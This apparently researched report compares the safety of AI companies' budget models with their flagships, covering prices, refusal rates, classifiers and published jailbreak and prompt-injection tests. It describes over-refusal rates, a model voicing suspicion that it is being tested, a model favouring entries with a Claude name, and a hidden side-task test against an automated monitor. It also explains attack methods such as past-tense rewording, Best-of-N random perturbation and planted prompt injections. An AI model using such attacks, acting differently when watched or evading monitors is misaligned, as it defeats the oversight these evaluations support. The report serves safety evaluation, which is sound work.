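# How safe budget AI models are compared with the same provider's flagship

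## What budget tiers are and how their safety can be compared

A budget tier is a cheaper, usually smaller and faster model that an AI company sells alongside its flagship, the most capable model it offers the public at the time. Examples are Luna at OpenAI, Haiku at Anthropic, and Flash, Flash-Lite and lately Hydrogen at Google. Customers reach both tiers through the same apps and programming interface (API), often under one family name, so they could easily assume that both are equally safe. Their safety can be compared by looking at how reliably each model declines harmful requests, how easily someone can trick it into complying, what other protections the company puts around it, and how fully the company tests it and publishes the results.

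### Prices, and who ends up with the cheap model

Providers sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their flagships because a large model needs more computation for every word it reads or writes, and much paid work, such as sorting emails or pulling dates out of invoices, doesn't need one. Providers charge per token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for output than for input. The prices below are in US dollars per million tokens, with the input price first.

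| Provider | Budget model | Flagship | Flagship costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40 | 80 times as much |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Fable 5.1, $10 / $50 | 100 times as much |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, $1.50 / $7.50 | Gemini 4 Argon, $4 / $20 | 2.7 times as much |

The Luna price comes from OpenAI, and the Astra price from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a daily price tracker. The Haiku rate, from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens; longer prompts cost five times as much. The Fable rate comes from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of early October 2026. For Google, the Hydrogen price comes from TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), and the Argon price, which takes effect on December 1, comes from Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026).

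Google's row looks odd because Hydrogen is closer to a mid-tier model than a budget one. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as the workhorse beneath the stronger Carbon and Argon models, and its price is close to the $2 / $10 that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their middle tiers, Sol and Sonnet. Google's cheapest model is an old Flash-Lite at $0.10 / $0.40. A "budget" model can therefore be priced at a third of the flagship or at a hundredth, and there is no reason to expect both to be equally safe.

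The tier and price attached to a model name can also change. In June 2026, Sol was OpenAI's flagship and Luna cost $1 / $6. By late September, Sol was a mid-range model below Astra, and Luna's input price had fallen to a tenth of its June level (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

Free users are the most visible group on the cheap models. Anthropic lets anyone with a free Claude account select Haiku 5.5, and Google gives developers a free allowance on Hydrogen but none on Argon. Heavier users can land on a small model too: when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT switched people to a mini version once they had used up their allowance. (The cheapest model is not automatically the free user's model, though. At the end of October 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Luna in its Work and Codex products and not in ordinary chat.)

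Budget tiers are also meant for developers who have a lot of text to process. OpenAI suggests its cheaper tiers for large-scale document analysis and for classifying customer interactions, and Google recommends Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for translation and simple data processing. Anthropic also suggests Haiku for live support and voice agents. Someone using a shop's support bot may well be talking to a budget model and has no way to tell.

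Budget models can also serve as sub-agents. An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or browsing, and a large agent can split a job into pieces and hand them to smaller ones. Anthropic suggests having Fable or Opus plan the work and many copies of Haiku carry it out in parallel. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) also presents Hydrogen as a model for agent work. A customer who chose the flagship for its safety record can therefore have budget models opening the web pages and emails, where an attacker would put a prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside content to redirect the agent).

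### How companies make a small model

Companies publish little about how they train their models, but the general process is standard. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. A small model has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, so each step of training and each token of output takes less computation. Many developers also use distillation, in which they train the small model to reproduce a large "teacher" model's answers or its probabilities for each possible next token. Post-training then uses worked examples and feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Refusal training is part of this stage, and a company has to do it, or at least check it, for each model it sells.

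Anthropic (2026) describes the training of Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in nearly the same words. It says both were pretrained on large and varied data, then given "substantial post-training" towards the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The data for both include synthetic text from other models, which is consistent with distillation but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). Similar methods could still involve very different amounts of safety work, and experiments are needed to show whether trained refusals survive distillation.

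### Two layers of protection

Refusal training changes the model itself, so the protection is present wherever the model is used. The company can add, tune or remove system-level safeguards without retraining the model, because they are separate from it.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) shows how the layers fit together. The model has learned to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Separate classifiers check its output for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as it writes. If a classifier flags a serious case, the system can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If that model classifies the answer as disallowed, the system withholds it from the user. Flags can also lead to a review of the whole account, which may reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single conversation. OpenAI says the "exact configurations" vary across its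 models, so two tiers launched on the same day may have different outer layers.

Two products can differ only in the filters around the model. Finout, a company that tracks cloud spending, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one underlying model, offered to the public as Fable with classifiers on cybersecurity and biology queries, and to approved partners as Mythos without them. The differences between tiers are subtler. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the biology and chemistry filters it had used for the older Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has a broader set that also restricts some legitimate but risky biology research. Anthropic made this choice because it considers the cheaper models less able to help develop new weapons. If that estimate is right, the lighter filters are proportionate to the risk.

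Most published safety scores measure the model alone. Anthropic says its agent tests leave out the protections in its products unless it notes otherwise. It runs its election tests both on the bare API and on the claude.ai website, where the model also receives Anthropic's standing instructions. Results on the website aren't always better. Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of the long test conversations on the API but only 87% on the website. A journalist or outside researcher who types requests into a public app is testing the model and the app's protections together, and usually can't tell which of them stopped an answer. A good result from an app can therefore make the model seem better at refusing than it is, and a company's scores for the model alone can understate the protection people get when they use its products.

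### The measures

The safe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or safely redirects. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. The two rates have to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safe-response rate. Anthropic's single-message election test had 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. Haiku 5.5 handled all the harmful requests safely and refused one legitimate request (0.33%).

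Attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the harmful output, as scored by a person or an automated judge. It is the usual measure for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse) and for prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times in each of 54 scenarios. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts worked against Haiku 4.5, compared with less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5.

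Attackers can usually try again, so some tests report success within n attempts: the chance that at least one of n tries works. If every try succeeds with the same probability p, and the tries are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one model fails on 1% of attempts and another on 2%, so that both look excellent on a single attempt. The chance that an attacker has succeeded at least once is 10% against the first model and 18% against the second after 10 attempts, and 63% and 87% after 100. After 500 attempts, both figures are above 99%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success against the 1% model and 35 against the 2% model. The safer model therefore doubles the attacker's work, which is worth something, but a patient attacker is still very likely to succeed.

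Price also matters, because an attacker with a fixed amount of money can break a cheaper model more easily even if its failure rate is the same. Suppose a flagship and a budget model both fail on 1% of attack attempts, and the budget model costs an eightieth as much. The money for 10 tries at the flagship, which give about a 10% chance of success, pays for 800 tries of the same length at the budget model, which make success almost certain. The outer layer can limit this advantage, for example by banning the attacker's account after 20 tries.

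Real attempts are not independent. A 1% failure rate might mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting through, or that one request in a hundred gets through every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. Attackers also learn from failures, and may find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests without redesign. Measuring success over repeated attempts is therefore better than calculating it from a single-attempt rate. On a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Haiku's rate ranged from 0.2% in coding to 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen, so the risk of using it depends heavily on the task.

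### What a fair comparison needs

The two models should come from the same generation. On that same benchmark, Haiku 4.5 fell to attackers within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time, so one year of progress within the budget tier made a far bigger difference than the step from Haiku 5.5 up to Opus 5.5. In early October 2026 Anthropic's price list still had Haiku 4.5 next to Opus 5.5. Anyone who compared those two would have found an enormous gap and might have blamed the small model's size, when most of the gap was age. (For a customer choosing between them that week, the gap was real all the same. What a buyer gets and what size does to safety are separate questions.)

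To compare two models' safety, both need the same test and the same grader. Companies don't always run the same tests on every tier. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5's biological and chemical abilities, without the trials with human experts and participants, because the model is not at the frontier. Automated graders also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that the default grader on one instruction-following benchmark often mis-scored answers, and that a stronger grader did better. Safety tests rely on the same kind of grader.

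Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, should also match, and default settings do not ensure this. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the default thinking level as medium for 3.8 Flash and high for the costlier 3.1 Pro, so a test at default settings compares models that differ in both size and amount of thinking. Safeguards need the same care because a biology test through Anthropic's live products would partly measure the difference between the Haiku and Opus filters.

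A comparison also needs enough trials. Zero failures in 300 requests, as in the election test, is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,300 attempts on each model. Repeating the same prompts helps less than the added number of attempts suggests. Anthropic gave its models 61 prohibited cyber requests, ten times each. Haiku 5.5, the budget model, refused 84.3% of the time, and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. The 3.3-point difference is equivalent to two requests out of 61, and a slightly different set of requests could reverse it.

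### Refusing and being unable

A weak model can look safe because it is bad at the harmful task. If a test counts only completed harm, a model that agrees to help but fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

Inability is most easily mistaken for safety in agent tests, where one mistake in a long chain of steps can make the whole task fail. In August 2025 GPT-5 completed 96.7% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark that requires many tool calls, GPT-5 mini 74.1%, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest, 35.5%. A model that fails nearly two thirds of ordinary tasks will probably fail many criminal ones too, whether or not it was trained to refuse them. The tiers were closer on short, self-contained problems (94.6% for GPT-5 and 85.2% for nano on a mathematics competition), so inability is less likely to prevent harm when the harmful output is a single answer. Weakness can also make a model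 look worse than its developers intended, for instance when it fails to recognize a disguised harmful request or mistakes a harmless one for a threat.

Evaluators can distinguish better behaviour from lack of skill by recording whether a model declined, tried and failed, or succeeded, and by also giving it harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a secret harmful side task while being watched by an automated monitor that couldn't read their reasoning. On one version of the test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Anthropic explains that Haiku often declined to try, and that the monitor caught most of its attempts. Only the refusals are evidence of better behaviour, because the failed attempts may just reflect a lack of skill.

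Cheap models that are safe only because they lack dangerous abilities also lose that safety as they improve. In October 2025, Anthropic judged that Haiku 4.5 posed only limited risks in the production of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A year later, it treats Haiku 5.5, at a tenth of the price, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to someone with a basic technical background.

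## GPT-4o mini and the other small models of 2024

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced their 2024 budget models, so these results are no guide to choosing a model today. They are still useful because outside researchers ran the same tests on several 2024 models from the same provider and published enough detail to check which gaps between them were real. The main small models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sold alongside GPT-4o; Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sold alongside 1.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, sold alongside Sonnet and Opus. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed that autumn.

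### The launch of GPT-4o mini

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on July 18, 2024, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, calculated that GPT-4o cost 33 times as much for input and 25 times as much for output. GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT the day it was released, for free users and most paying ones.

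OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), states that the model had the "same safety mitigations built-in as GPT-4o". OpenAI said it filtered hate speech, adult content and spam out of the pretraining data, then used human feedback to bring the model's answers into line with company policy. More than 70 outside experts had tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI said their findings helped improve both models, but it did not say that they had tested GPT-4o mini. The post gives GPT-4o mini's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no refusal or jailbreak rates. It is therefore unclear whether the mitigations worked equally well in both models, since the same training could have less effect on a smaller network.

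### The instruction hierarchy

GPT-4o mini also had a protection against prompt injection that OpenAI had not yet given its flagship. A chat model reads a system message from the app's developer, messages from the user, and text from tools, such as search results. Models of the time often gave instructions the same weight wherever they came from, which left them open to this kind of attack.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, the user second, and outside content last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them. If the model can't proceed without the ignored instruction, it should refuse.

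The OpenAI team taught this with two kinds of synthetic examples. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To get realistic attacks for web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompt injections that confused the first. They put these into search results and trained the first model to answer as it would have without them.

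"The Instruction Hierarchy" tested its method on GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning one copy with the hierarchy examples and one without. The examples improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks, so the model seems to have learned something broader than the attacks it saw. Describing the hierarchy in the system message instead of training on it worked much less well. The model trained on the examples also refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious.

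According to OpenAI, GPT-4o mini "in the API" was the first model to use this method, so the cheaper model got it before GPT-4o, which had gone on sale two months earlier. OpenAI gave no reason, but it may be that GPT-4o mini was the next model out and that Eric Wallace, first author on the hierarchy paper, is listed among the leads in its launch post. The statement covers only the API version, so people using GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT may not have had the same protection. Willison also doubted that the method would be a complete defence. Still, a budget model can get a new safeguard first simply because it is the newest model.

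### Siblings under the same attacks

The published tests of these models measured jailbreaks but not prompt injection, where the hierarchy should have helped most. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested a very simple attack, in which another model reworded each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past. Each request got 20 attempts, and the attack succeeded if GPT-4, acting as judge, found at least one harmful answer. Asked directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each complied with 1% of the requests. The researchers then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

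In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program that sends the same request repeatedly, with random superficial changes, until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people reviewed every answer it flagged as a jailbreak. The team switched off Google's optional safety filter, as an attacker would.

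The table shows attack success rates, so lower is safer. The last column is a 95% margin of error for the difference, calculated for this report from the number of requests. A gap smaller than the margin could easily be due to chance.

| Attack | Small model | Larger sibling | Small model was | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | GPT-4o mini, 83% | GPT-4o, 88% | 5 points better | 9.7 |
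| Future tense | GPT-4o mini, 42% | GPT-4o, 61% | 19 points better | 13.6 |
| Past tense | o1-mini, 84% | o1-preview, 78% | 6 points worse | 10.8 |
| Future tense | o1-mini, 45% | o1-preview, 56% | 11 points better | 13.8 |
| Best-of-N, text | GPT-4o mini, 94.9% | GPT-4o, 88.7% | 6.2 points worse | 6.0 |
| Best-of-N, images | GPT-4o mini, 67% | GPT-4o, 56% | 11 points worse | 10.6 |
| Best-of-N, text | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 63.5% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 49.7% | 13.8 points worse | 10.8 |
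| Best-of-N, images | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 46% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 25% | 21 points worse | 10.3 |
| Best-of-N, audio | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 59% | 12 points worse | 10.4 |

The only gap on the tense attacks that exceeds the margin is for future-tense requests, which GPT-4o mini resisted clearly better than GPT-4o. The gap was much the same with Llama 3 70B as a second judge (25% against 47%), but much smaller under a simple rule-based check (49% against 52%), which I would not give much weight.

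It also classified 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to the direct requests as jailbreaks, while GPT-4 classified 1% that way. The results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, also partly reflect protection outside the models, because OpenAI's input filters blocked an average of 27% of the past-tense requests.

Newer models weren't always safer either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which GPT-4o mini replaced in ChatGPT, complied with 74% of the past-tense requests and 25% of the future-tense ones. GPT-4o mini complied with 42% of the future-tense requests.

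Under Best-of-N, the small model did worse in all five comparisons. Both GPT-4o gaps only just exceed the margin, but the margin is probably too wide because it was calculated as if the two models' results were independent. Both models were given the same requests, and the same ones tended to be hard for both. The Gemini gaps are clearer, especially for images.

Both sets of results fit OpenAI's claim that the two models share mitigations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the similar success rates of past-tense attacks as a sign that OpenAI had aligned both models in the same way, which would give them the same weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues exploited randomness in the models' answers. One possible explanation, though it is a guess, is that a small model with the same training as the larger one could still refuse less consistently when the text is garbled.

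### What the flagship's advantage was worth

Hughes and colleagues found that success rose predictably with the number of attempts N, roughly following

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ.

A model with a larger a is harder to break at the start, and one with a larger b loses its resistance faster as attempts add up. Many models had a similar b but very different values of a, so a safer model's advantage was mostly that it took more attempts to break.

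In published tests, attackers succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-4o mini within 100 attempts, and on 66% of requests to GPT-4o within 500. Their success rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash was 42% after 1,000 attempts, compared with 30% against Gemini 1.5 Pro after 1,000 and 48% after 7,200. Interpolating between these figures gives roughly three to five times as many attempts to reach the same success rate against the flagship.

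The 100-attempt run against GPT-4o mini cost $3.21. The 500-attempt run against GPT-4o used five times as many attempts and cost $43.30, about 13 times as much, for nearly the same success rate. About 95% of the GPT-4o mini bill was for the automated grader, so the gap would be even larger for attackers who read the answers themselves, since they would pay far less.

Factors other than size also mattered. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported that the attack succeeded on 69.2% of requests to o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. Both were small models, so OpenAI's reasoning training probably explains the difference. Among Anthropic's models, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 10,000 attempts and on 92% of those to the older, more expensive Claude 3 Opus.

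The evidence on Claude 3 Haiku is less informative. Stronger attacks in 2024 succeeded on every test request against the Claude 3 models, so these results can't show whether Haiku is more vulnerable than the larger models.

### Grades for ordinary misuse

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models with single messages of the kind a user with little or moderate expertise might write. This is closer to how most people ask for something harmful than running thousands of automated attempts. The messages cover 12 categories of harm, and a group of specialised models grades the answers. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language.

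The first results, from December 2024, show no difference in grade between a provider's small and large commercial models. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both graded Very Good, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are both graded Good. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also graded Good, but Flash is not listed. Mistral's large and small models both rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with output moderation, so moderation affected their grades more than model size did.

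However, a shared grade is weak evidence of equal safety. The grades compare a model's rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference built from small open-weight models (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). A grade of Good covers rates from half to one and a half times the reference rate. Two models from the same provider could therefore both be graded Good even if one gave three times as many unsafe answers as the other. In MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, the Good band for indiscriminate weapons runs from 12.2% to 36.6% unsafe answers. The automated graders also flag many safe answers as unsafe, and the resulting uncertainty can span several grades.

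AILuminate also doesn't penalize models for refusing harmless requests. This matters for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a high rate of over-refusal despite its Very Good grade. These results suggest that the model learned to refuse anything resembling a harmful request, without learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, the model also refused more harmless requests. With refusals making up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With refusals at 2% of the examples, the attack still worked 24% of the time, and the model refused only 6% of the borderline requests.

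### The models that replaced them

OpenAI followed GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and then Luna, which now costs less than GPT-4o mini did at launch. Anthropic moved on to Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Google to several newer Flash and Flash-Lite models. Researchers have also moved on to newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes tests on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy from three levels to five.

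Flagships have become much harder to jailbreak. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest automated attack worked in 5% to 9% of attempts against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In 2024, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 57% of requests after a single rewording into the past tense. The attacks and graders differ, so the comparison is rough. The 2026 study also covers only expensive models.

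## Claude Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on October 15, 2025, and claimed that it misbehaved less often than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In the launch text, carried by CMSWire (2025), Anthropic promised coding about as good as that of Sonnet 4, its mid-tier model from five months earlier, at a third of the cost. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o mini with little more than an assurance about its safety, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 includes refusal rates, attack tests and a behavioural audit, mostly alongside results for another Claude model.

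Sonnet 4.5 is the fairer comparison because it came out about two weeks before Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.1 was the most expensive of the three, but it came out in August 2025 and belonged to the previous generation, so any gap between it and Haiku partly reflects Haiku's newer training.

### Refusing the right requests

Anthropic tested each model with single messages that plainly broke its usage policy and with harmless messages on sensitive subjects. The table gives the results for the models alone, with margins of error in percentage points.

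| Model | Harmless responses to violating requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.38% (± 0.21) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% (± 0.22) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |
| Haiku 3.5 | 99.72% (± 0.20) | 4.26% (± 0.75) |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are indistinguishable on both measures. Opus 4.1 did worse on harmful requests, giving a harmful response 1.24% of the time, twice Haiku 4.5's rate. The gap of 0.62 points is well above the combined margin of error, √(0.21² + 0.29²) = 0.36. But most of the gap comes from the default mode, in which the models answer quickly. With extended thinking, which lets them reason at length first, the gap shrinks to 0.30 points, within the margin of 0.46.

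The difference between the two Haikus is borderline. Haiku 3.5's lead of 0.34 points slightly exceeds the combined margin of 0.29, but Haiku 3.5 had no extended thinking. With both models in default mode, the lead is 0.32 points, within the combined margin of 0.35, and Anthropic also reports no significant difference.

The newer models clearly did better on harmless requests. Haiku 3.5 refused about one in 23, including a question about the warning signs of radicalization that parents should look for, while the newer models almost never refused. Haiku 4.5 therefore kept nearly all of its predecessor's caution about harmful requests without the over-refusal, which the 2024 models had not managed.

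One bias test used questions about people from different social groups, sometimes with the answer in the text and sometimes without enough information to tell. When the text contained the answer, accuracy did fall with model size, from 90.7% for Opus 4.1 to 82.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 71.2% for Haiku 4.5. When it didn't, all three were right at least 98% of the time. Haiku 4.5 may have learned not to make assumptions about people, but been worse at noticing when the text already gave the answer.

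### Long conversations and weapons science

Anthropic also generated conversations of up to 15 turns, because people with bad intentions rarely put the whole request in one message. The conversations covered subjects such as biological weapons, romance scams and violent extremism, and Anthropic graded them against a rubric written for each case. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed 5% or less in every area. Anthropic describes Haiku 4.5 as largely in line with Sonnet 4.5 but gives no figures for Sonnet, so a modest gap between them could have gone unreported.

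Much of the improvement came from tracking where a conversation was going. In one example, a user claimed to be a molecular biologist working on precision medicine, then drifted towards questions that didn't fit that job. Haiku 3.5 more often kept relying on the user's original claim, while Haiku 4.5 detected the change.

In response to single messages about weapons science, though, Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave too much information. Asked how to synthesize the smallpox virus from scratch, it gave long caveats and legal restrictions and then outlined a theoretical route. Haiku 3.5 refused the same request. Anthropic judged that the answer was not nearly detailed enough to help someone cause harm, and said it was working on more consistent refusals for future launches. The lapses were rare and likely came from the same change that fixed the over-refusal, which made the model more likely to treat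 questions about sensitive subjects, such as radicalization, as well-intentioned.

### Coding agents and hidden instructions

Haiku 4.5 scored 100% on Anthropic's existing test of malicious coding requests, as did Haiku 3.5, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7%. Anthropic then wrote a harder test, with 49 malicious requests (for malware, destructive attacks on websites and covert monitoring software) and 61 permitted security requests. It ran this test on the models alone and again with extra safety instructions in the system prompt and the file-reading tool. It did not run the harder test on Opus 4.1.

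| Model | Refused malicious, alone | Helped with permitted, alone | Refused malicious, with instructions | Helped with permitted, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 88.9% | 99.2% | 87.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 66.6% |

Without the instructions, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 helped with malicious requests about equally often, differing by about one request out of 49. Sonnet 4.5 helped with more of the 61 legitimate security requests, about five more than Haiku 4.5 without the instructions and about seven or eight more with them.

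The instructions mattered far more than the choice of model. They raised Haiku 4.5's refusal rate by 30 points with almost no loss of helpfulness. Haiku 3.5 gained only 10 points from the same instructions and became much less helpful. A budget model that follows instructions poorly therefore gets less protection from the same text. Developers who build on the API without such instructions get closer to the 69% refusal rate.

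To test for prompt injection, Anthropic planted hostile instructions in three settings and counted how often the model followed them, shown in the table as attack success rates. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting a model to outside services, which here were simulated email, chat and shared documents.

| Setting | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, model alone | 27.8% | 22.0% | not supported |
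| Computer use, with classifiers | 7.6% | 17.4% | not supported |
| MCP services, model alone | 7.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Command-line tools, model alone | 6.6% | 4.0% | 8.4% |

Anthropic gives no margins of error here, so the smaller gaps may be noise. In computer use, where a model operates a desktop by clicking and typing, attacks hijacked Haiku 4.5 somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 without the classifiers, but less than half as often with them. The classifiers stopped nearly three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks on Haiku and only about a fifth of those on Sonnet. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may have paired Haiku with a newer version of the classifier, in which case Haiku's better score has little to do with the model itself.

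Gray Swan also ran its own prompt-injection benchmark, allowing up to ten attempts per scenario, and Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model variants. A year later, the same model did very poorly against the newer Gray Swan attacks described earlier, so its good score in 2025 showed resistance only to attacks known at the time. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's trained attacker also succeeded in 19% of its attempts on computer use.

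### The audit behind the "safest model" claim

Anthropic based its main safety claim on an automated behavioural audit, which looks for bad behaviour that nobody wrote a specific test for. An auditor model receives a short instruction about what to probe, then writes a system prompt for the model under test, plays the user, and invents tools and their outputs. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. A grader model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 100 on each of 18 traits, including cooperation with terrorism, deception of users, excessive flattery and attempts to avoid being shut down. Anthropic scored 830 transcripts for Haiku 4.5 and averaged the results.

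Haiku 4.5 showed slightly less misaligned behaviour overall than Sonnet 4.5 and far less than Haiku 3.5. An Anthropic spokesperson told VentureBeat that its rate of misaligned behaviour was "statistically significantly lower" than that of Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, and The Decoder called it the safest model in the series so far.

Anthropic was more careful in the system card, where it thought Haiku 4.5 was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5 but was "not confident in the finer-grained comparisons" needed to establish that. The two statements are compatible, because statistical significance accounts for chance but not for a test that measures one model differently from another.

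Such a bias could arise because Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and grader, so it graded its own transcripts as well as Haiku's. Anthropic has seen some favouritism in these models. When Haiku 4.5 was given a table of made-up performance figures with anonymous labels, it picked the best performer. When one of the weaker entries had a Claude name, it picked that entry and justified the choice, but only if the performance gap was small. If Sonnet favoured itself in the same way, Haiku's lead would be an underestimate. A larger problem would bias the comparison in Haiku's favour.

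### A model that recognizes the test

Haiku 4.5 clearly wrote that it might be in a test in 9% of the audit transcripts, or about 75 of the 830. That was somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Opus 4.1. Anthropic had added a filter to make the scenarios more realistic. In an earlier version without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was over seven times that of Opus 4.1.

The 9% of conversations in which Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested could affect its average more than a random 9% would. They came mostly from scenarios that used more aggressive methods to provoke bad behaviour, where a badly behaved model would be most likely to show it. The count also leaves out any suspicion that Haiku 4.5 didn't voice. Opus 4.1 voiced suspicion far less often, so it may in effect have taken a harder test, which makes its comparison with Haiku the least trustworthy.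 The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 is fairer because its level of awareness was similar, but the lead there was slight.

The model's awareness of being tested was a bigger problem in a separate set of tests, which give it a chance to blackmail someone, let someone die or frame someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic declined to report full results because the model showed so many signs of recognizing all three scenarios that its good behaviour proved little. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*, Anthropic has since said that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has a perfect score on this evaluation. Such a score can mislead, according to the same article, because when Anthropic trained a model on prompts very similar to the test, the model blackmailed less but behaved no better on a separate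 alignment assessment.

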